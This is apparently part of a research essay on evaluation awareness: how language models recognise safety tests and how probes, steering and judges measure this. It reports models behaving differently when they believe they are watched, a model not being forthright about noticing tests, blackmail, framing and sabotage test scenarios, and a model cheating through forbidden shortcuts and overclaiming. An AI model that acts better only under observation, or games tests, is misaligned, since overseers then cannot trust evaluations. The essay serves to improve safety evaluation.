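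A perfect test record becomes weaker evidence in the same way. A thousand tests without a failure would normally give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model recognised 950 of them, only the other 50 are informative, and the limit rises to about 6%. Even 6% is too low if the tests it recognises are the contrived ones, since those often give the strongest incentive to misbehave.

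Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined early versions of Opus 4.6 before its release. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. The organisation expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

### Three measures that disagree

Researchers can ask a model afterwards whether an interaction was a test, search its reasoning for spontaneous mentions of testing, or look in its activations for signs that it recognised a test. Asking may prompt a judgement that the model hadn't made before, the same weakness as in asking about its user's gender. Searching the reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down.

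The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used the first two measures on three Claude models. Its test conversations simulated work inside an AI company, where a model might sabotage safety research.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
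| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested almost four-fifths less often than Opus 4.5, but when asked, it recognized tests more than three times as often. A developer who tracked only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

The 45.5% probably exaggerates the improvement, though. A model can recognise more tests simply by answering "evaluation" more readily, and the institute's summary doesn't give the share of real conversations that each model also called evaluations. Choosing from a pair avoids this problem, since exactly one of the two is a test and guessing scores 50%. On d′, the measure of discrimination that Zhang and colleagues used for blame, the pairs give

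d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

or 0.82 for Opus 4.5 and 1.19 for Opus 4.6. If both tasks draw on the same evidence and the model had become no readier to answer "evaluation", this gain would have raised recognition of single tests from 12.5% to only about 22%. Much of the remaining rise may reflect a greater willingness to give that answer.

Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use but "not consistently forthright" about it. This assumes that the model recognised the tests while it was working, but it might have realised only when someone asked. How often a model mentions evaluation also depends heavily on the test. One model mentioned it in 2.3% of the institute's interactions, but Apollo saw a high rate of mentions in early versions of the same model.

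A third answer comes from the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in a set of behavioural tests, only the activations suggested awareness of being tested in 6.5% of the model's turns, only the text did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear, and the rest showed no sign. So the model mentioned being tested in less than 5% of the turns where its activations clearly suggested awareness. The activations clearly suggested awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model wrote that it might be in a test, whereas a reliable detector should have caught nearly all of them.

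The two signs coincided about four times as often as they would by chance, so they are related. The rate of private awareness also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per transcript. The same analysis found private awareness in about 29% of transcripts, counting a transcript if any of its many turns showed it.

### Ordinary requests in exam format

Researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates, often with lettered options, and people chatting rarely write that way. A probe that detected only the template would therefore appear almost perfect.

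Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format and purpose of prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately, using tests and ordinary requests in both exam and casual format. The exam-format tests came from three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The casual-format tests were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations. The casual-format requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. For the exam-format requests, Devbunova had another model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

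The usual kind of probe is trained only on exam questions and casual requests. A second, balanced probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer indicated whether a prompt was an evaluation. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompt | Usual probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary requests in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
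| First lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe had learned to detect exam format. Devbunova had matched the exam questions and casual requests for length, so the probe could not have relied on length. It didn't rely on formal tone either, since it classified almost none of the ordinary requests as evaluations when they were rewritten in academic language without the exam template. Some of the first rewrites into exam format accidentally included answers. Removing the answers raised the share classified as evaluations from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, presumably because an unanswered question looks more like an exam.

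Devbunova concludes that the balanced probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, but it may instead have learned to recognize prompts that came from ChatGPT users by what those users tend to ask about. Both kinds of ordinary request began as ShareGPT messages, and rewriting a message as a multiple-choice question changes its format but keeps its subject.

The probe's perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. It classified every MuTual prompt as an evaluation, even though each was a single opening line from an everyday conversation and contained little to suggest a test. The model never saw the rest of the dialogue or the question about it. The probe could also have used length as a shortcut, since these lines were shorter than the other prompts. Devbunova acknowledges that they only stand in for conversational tests.

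Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluations. We would expect the balanced probe to fail on new sources if it had memorised its training sources. But the model may not have recognised these prompts as tests, in which case the probe was right about the model and only the datasets' labels were wrong. A researcher could check whether the probe learned the source by testing it on ordinary requests from a collection not used in training, again rewritten in exam format. If the probe classified only about 7% of them as evaluations, it would be much less plausible that it had learned the source.

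Asking the model directly has the same problem with format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models classify Devbunova's prompts. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random test above a random ordinary request, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on chat transcripts but only 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts. The balanced probe therefore almost perfectly separated prompts that the model could not tell apart when asked. Either the model has information it can't report, or the probe detected differences between datasets that the model doesn't treat as signs of a test.

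### A model that marks the tests it recognises

As with detectors of deception, researchers rarely know the right answer when they test a detector of evaluation awareness. A dataset's name shows who wrote a prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model recognised the prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues created labels for this by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, without discussing evaluation in its reasoning.

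They then tried to predict the symbol from activations that the model computed before writing it, using linear probes and two other methods. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, much like the decoders that Choi and colleagues used for users' traits. The scores use the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four datasets, the median score for the best version of each method was 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the lens and 0.63 for the oracles.

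The scores behind those medians vary widely between datasets. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the best probe scored 0.79 and the lens 0.82. On a set of prompts with deliberate hints of evaluation, both were close to chance. On a reasoning benchmark called BBH, the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97, so a high score there would not show that a method had detected recognition. A high text-only floor undermines a probe for age for the same reason.

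The probes' scores also depended on their training examples. Probes trained on contrasting statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" had median scores between 0.45 and 0.56, even though these statements seem well suited to finding a belief about who the model is talking to. The best probe was trained on passages in which the original model had mentioned evaluation in its own reasoning.

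A model might add the symbol to anything that looks like an exam, so the symbol's meaning also needs checking. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the model added it to 99.7% of answers. When the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation, the share fell to 0.1%, although the questions still looked like an exam. On HarmBench, telling the model that it *was* an evaluation raised the share from 5.0% to 94.3%. The model was therefore not relying on format alone. Telling it that it was in deployment changed little, which is reasonable because people can test a deployed model.

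Without such a statement, however, the symbol mostly appeared with exam-like cues. It appeared more often on questions that the original model had described as test questions, but slightly less often on prompts where the original model had mentioned an intention to evaluate it. Without the statement, the symbol is therefore better evidence that the model recognises an exam question than that it suspects an evaluator.

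Donnelly and colleagues built all the readouts on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the new version represents tests. The readouts' failure therefore doesn't show that the model's recognition was unreadable. But the cues were conspicuous, which should have made the task fairly easy. A developer who applies similar methods to a commercial model usually lacks the labels needed to discover that they are failing.

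### Recognising, mentioning and acting

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured whether six open models recognised tests and whether they mentioned them. Its probes came from 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted a real user with an evaluator. At the best layer, the probes separated benchmark prompts from real chats with scores above 0.7 in every model, but probes built the same way did no better than chance at predicting the symbol. A probe can evidently tell the two kinds of text apart and still be a poor guide to whether a model has recognised a particular test.

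A judge model then scored how clearly each reply showed awareness, from 0 to 3. For every model, at least 93.9% of replies scored 0. The probe's readings barely correlated with the judge's scores across prompts (below 0.19). Heidari and colleagues treat this as evidence that representation and mention differ. The evidence is weak because the comparison used prompts from a single benchmark and almost all the replies had the same score, which left little variation for the probe to predict.

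The steering results are more informative. Pushing activations towards "evaluator" made the Olmo models and the smaller Qwen model mention evaluation more often. The average score rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and by 0.2 in the larger Olmo model. Steering in this direction can therefore lead a model to talk about evaluation, though the model won't necessarily behave differently as a result.

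Studies disagree on whether reasoning about evaluation changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Bronson Schoen and others in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. They also cite *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about evaluation in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers.

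Knecht and colleagues' result is good evidence that the written statement about testing makes little difference in those models, but weaker evidence that recognising a test makes little difference. The prompt that raised the suspicion remains after the statement is removed, so the model could recognise the test again without writing anything. An inserted statement may also fail to convince a model that would otherwise see an ordinary request.

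Telling a model that it is being graded may also change its behavior for reasons other than a belief that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If a belief about being tested were responsible, these two introductions should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any reminder that the answer has consequences makes models more careful.

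Believing that nothing is at stake might have the reverse effect. When Nayan and colleagues described the same tasks as hypothetical, one DeepSeek model's outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. Ambiguous replies made up most of the difference, and compliance hardly changed. A model that believes a safety test is a harmless exercise could therefore look less safe than it would in real use, so developers can't assume that recognizing a test always makes a model look safer.

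### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic tried to remove Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. It compared the model's activations for a description of an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with those for a description of an AI having an ordinary conversation, then steered the model away from the first and toward the second. In automated behavioural tests, the steered model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increases were in helping with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts. Steering along random directions, or along three other directions meant to capture awareness of tests or fiction, had much smaller effects.

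This is better evidence of use than a probe provides, but Anthropic gives two explanations for it. The model may behave worse when it thinks a conversation is real, in which case the tests understate how often it would help with misuse. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and it may also do this with real requests. Measuring how often the same internal signal appears during genuine attempts at misuse would help decide between these explanations.

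Nayan and colleagues found the opposite effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering this model towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered it, by up to 7.5 percentage points either way. Steering along random directions had no such effect. The two models may respond differently to tests, or the two directions may represent different things despite their similar labels.

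In more dramatic scenarios, where Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misbehaviour stayed near zero after steering. In the blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated written mentions of evaluation, but the model often still seemed to recognise the test. Anthropic measured this by applying an activation oracle to 50 random tokens from each reply and counting a reply as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned evaluation. The low rate of blackmail is therefore less reassuring than it would be if steering had convinced the model that the scenario was real.

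That measure is a lenient one. If the oracle wrongly mentioned evaluation for just 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

of replies from a model that suspected nothing. To interpret the rate, one would need to run the same procedure on ordinary conversations. Until then, the steered model's good behaviour could mean that it wouldn't blackmail anyone, or that it still took the scenario for a test.

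### The newest Claude models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation significantly more than earlier models, so the rate of mentions has not simply kept falling since Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that the model's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, and that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a more demanding measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more required internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and a link between those signs and a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect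 of evaluation awareness*).

If the scores are right, recognition affected a choice in more than two-fifths of these tests. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, the choices changed. A model that recognises a test might refuse a request it would otherwise grant, or might only point out that the scenario looks artificial. The method also relies on a judge to connect an internal state with a choice. To confirm the connection, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the choice changed too.

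*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task by taking a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt reduced the share of attempts in which it cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

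peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one line in one environment. The line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well. A useful control would describe the environment as a live system whose owners review what agents do, since that suggests scrutiny without suggesting a test. Even so, the size of the difference between two versions of the same model shows how quickly a finding that awareness has little effect can go out of date.

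Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts across peralice's benchmark, which contains deliberate traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming test not designed as a trap, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have thought Fable 5.2 was much more honest than Opus 5.5.

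### What the model thinks the evaluator wants

To aim for a good result, a model that recognises an evaluator also needs a view of what the evaluator rewards. That view is a second-order belief about the interlocutor. A researcher could test whether a model acts on such a view by training one copy on documents stating that graders prefer short answers and users prefer long ones, training a second copy on documents stating the reverse, and comparing the lengths of their answers.

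If the first copy wrote shorter answers than the second, the model would be serving the grader, and if it wrote longer ones, the user. A fixed habit of writing short answers would produce the same length in both copies, so the experiment would be better evidence about motives than most measures of evaluation awareness. But it wouldn't require the model to notice that a particular conversation is a test, since a model that had learned to please graders in general might behave that way in every conversation.

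### What a developer can conclude

Suppose a developer gives a model 500 harmful requests from a public benchmark and it refuses 99% of them. If the model is only detecting test-like text, its caution depends on the format. It would be equally cautious with a student who pasted in the same question for homework, and less cautious with a criminal who wrote casually. In that case, the developer can rewrite the requests as real people would write them and rely on the new refusal rate. The first result would not show that the model was hiding its behaviour from evaluators.

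Changing a test's format may not stop a model from believing that it is talking to an evaluator. The model could still notice an empty database, a company that doesn't exist or a temptation too convenient to be real. A low reading on a probe for exam format would then be falsely reassuring. Using real requests avoids most of these artificial cues. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 repeat 9,000 requests that its staff had previously made in Claude Code, its programming tool, and flagged no sabotage. However, few everyday programming requests give a model any reason to sabotage them.

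Recognizing a test doesn't distort the result if the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. A developer can test for it by varying the signs that the model is being evaluated while keeping the request and its apparent consequences the same. The developer doesn't have to decide whether the model has a belief, but the result holds only for the signs the developer thought to vary.

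A model's mistakes could help to show whether it has a belief about who it is talking to. Donnelly and colleagues' model added its symbol to 14.8% of its replies to messages from WildChat, although some of those users may have been testing a chatbot. Suppose a model mistakes an ordinary user for an evaluator because her company's name sounds invented. If it then refuses more of her requests, stops taking shortcuts in her code and predicts that someone will grade its answer, a mistaken belief about her explains all three changes. If it only refuses more often, and only when she writes her questions with lettered options, then detecting the format is enough to explain the refusals.
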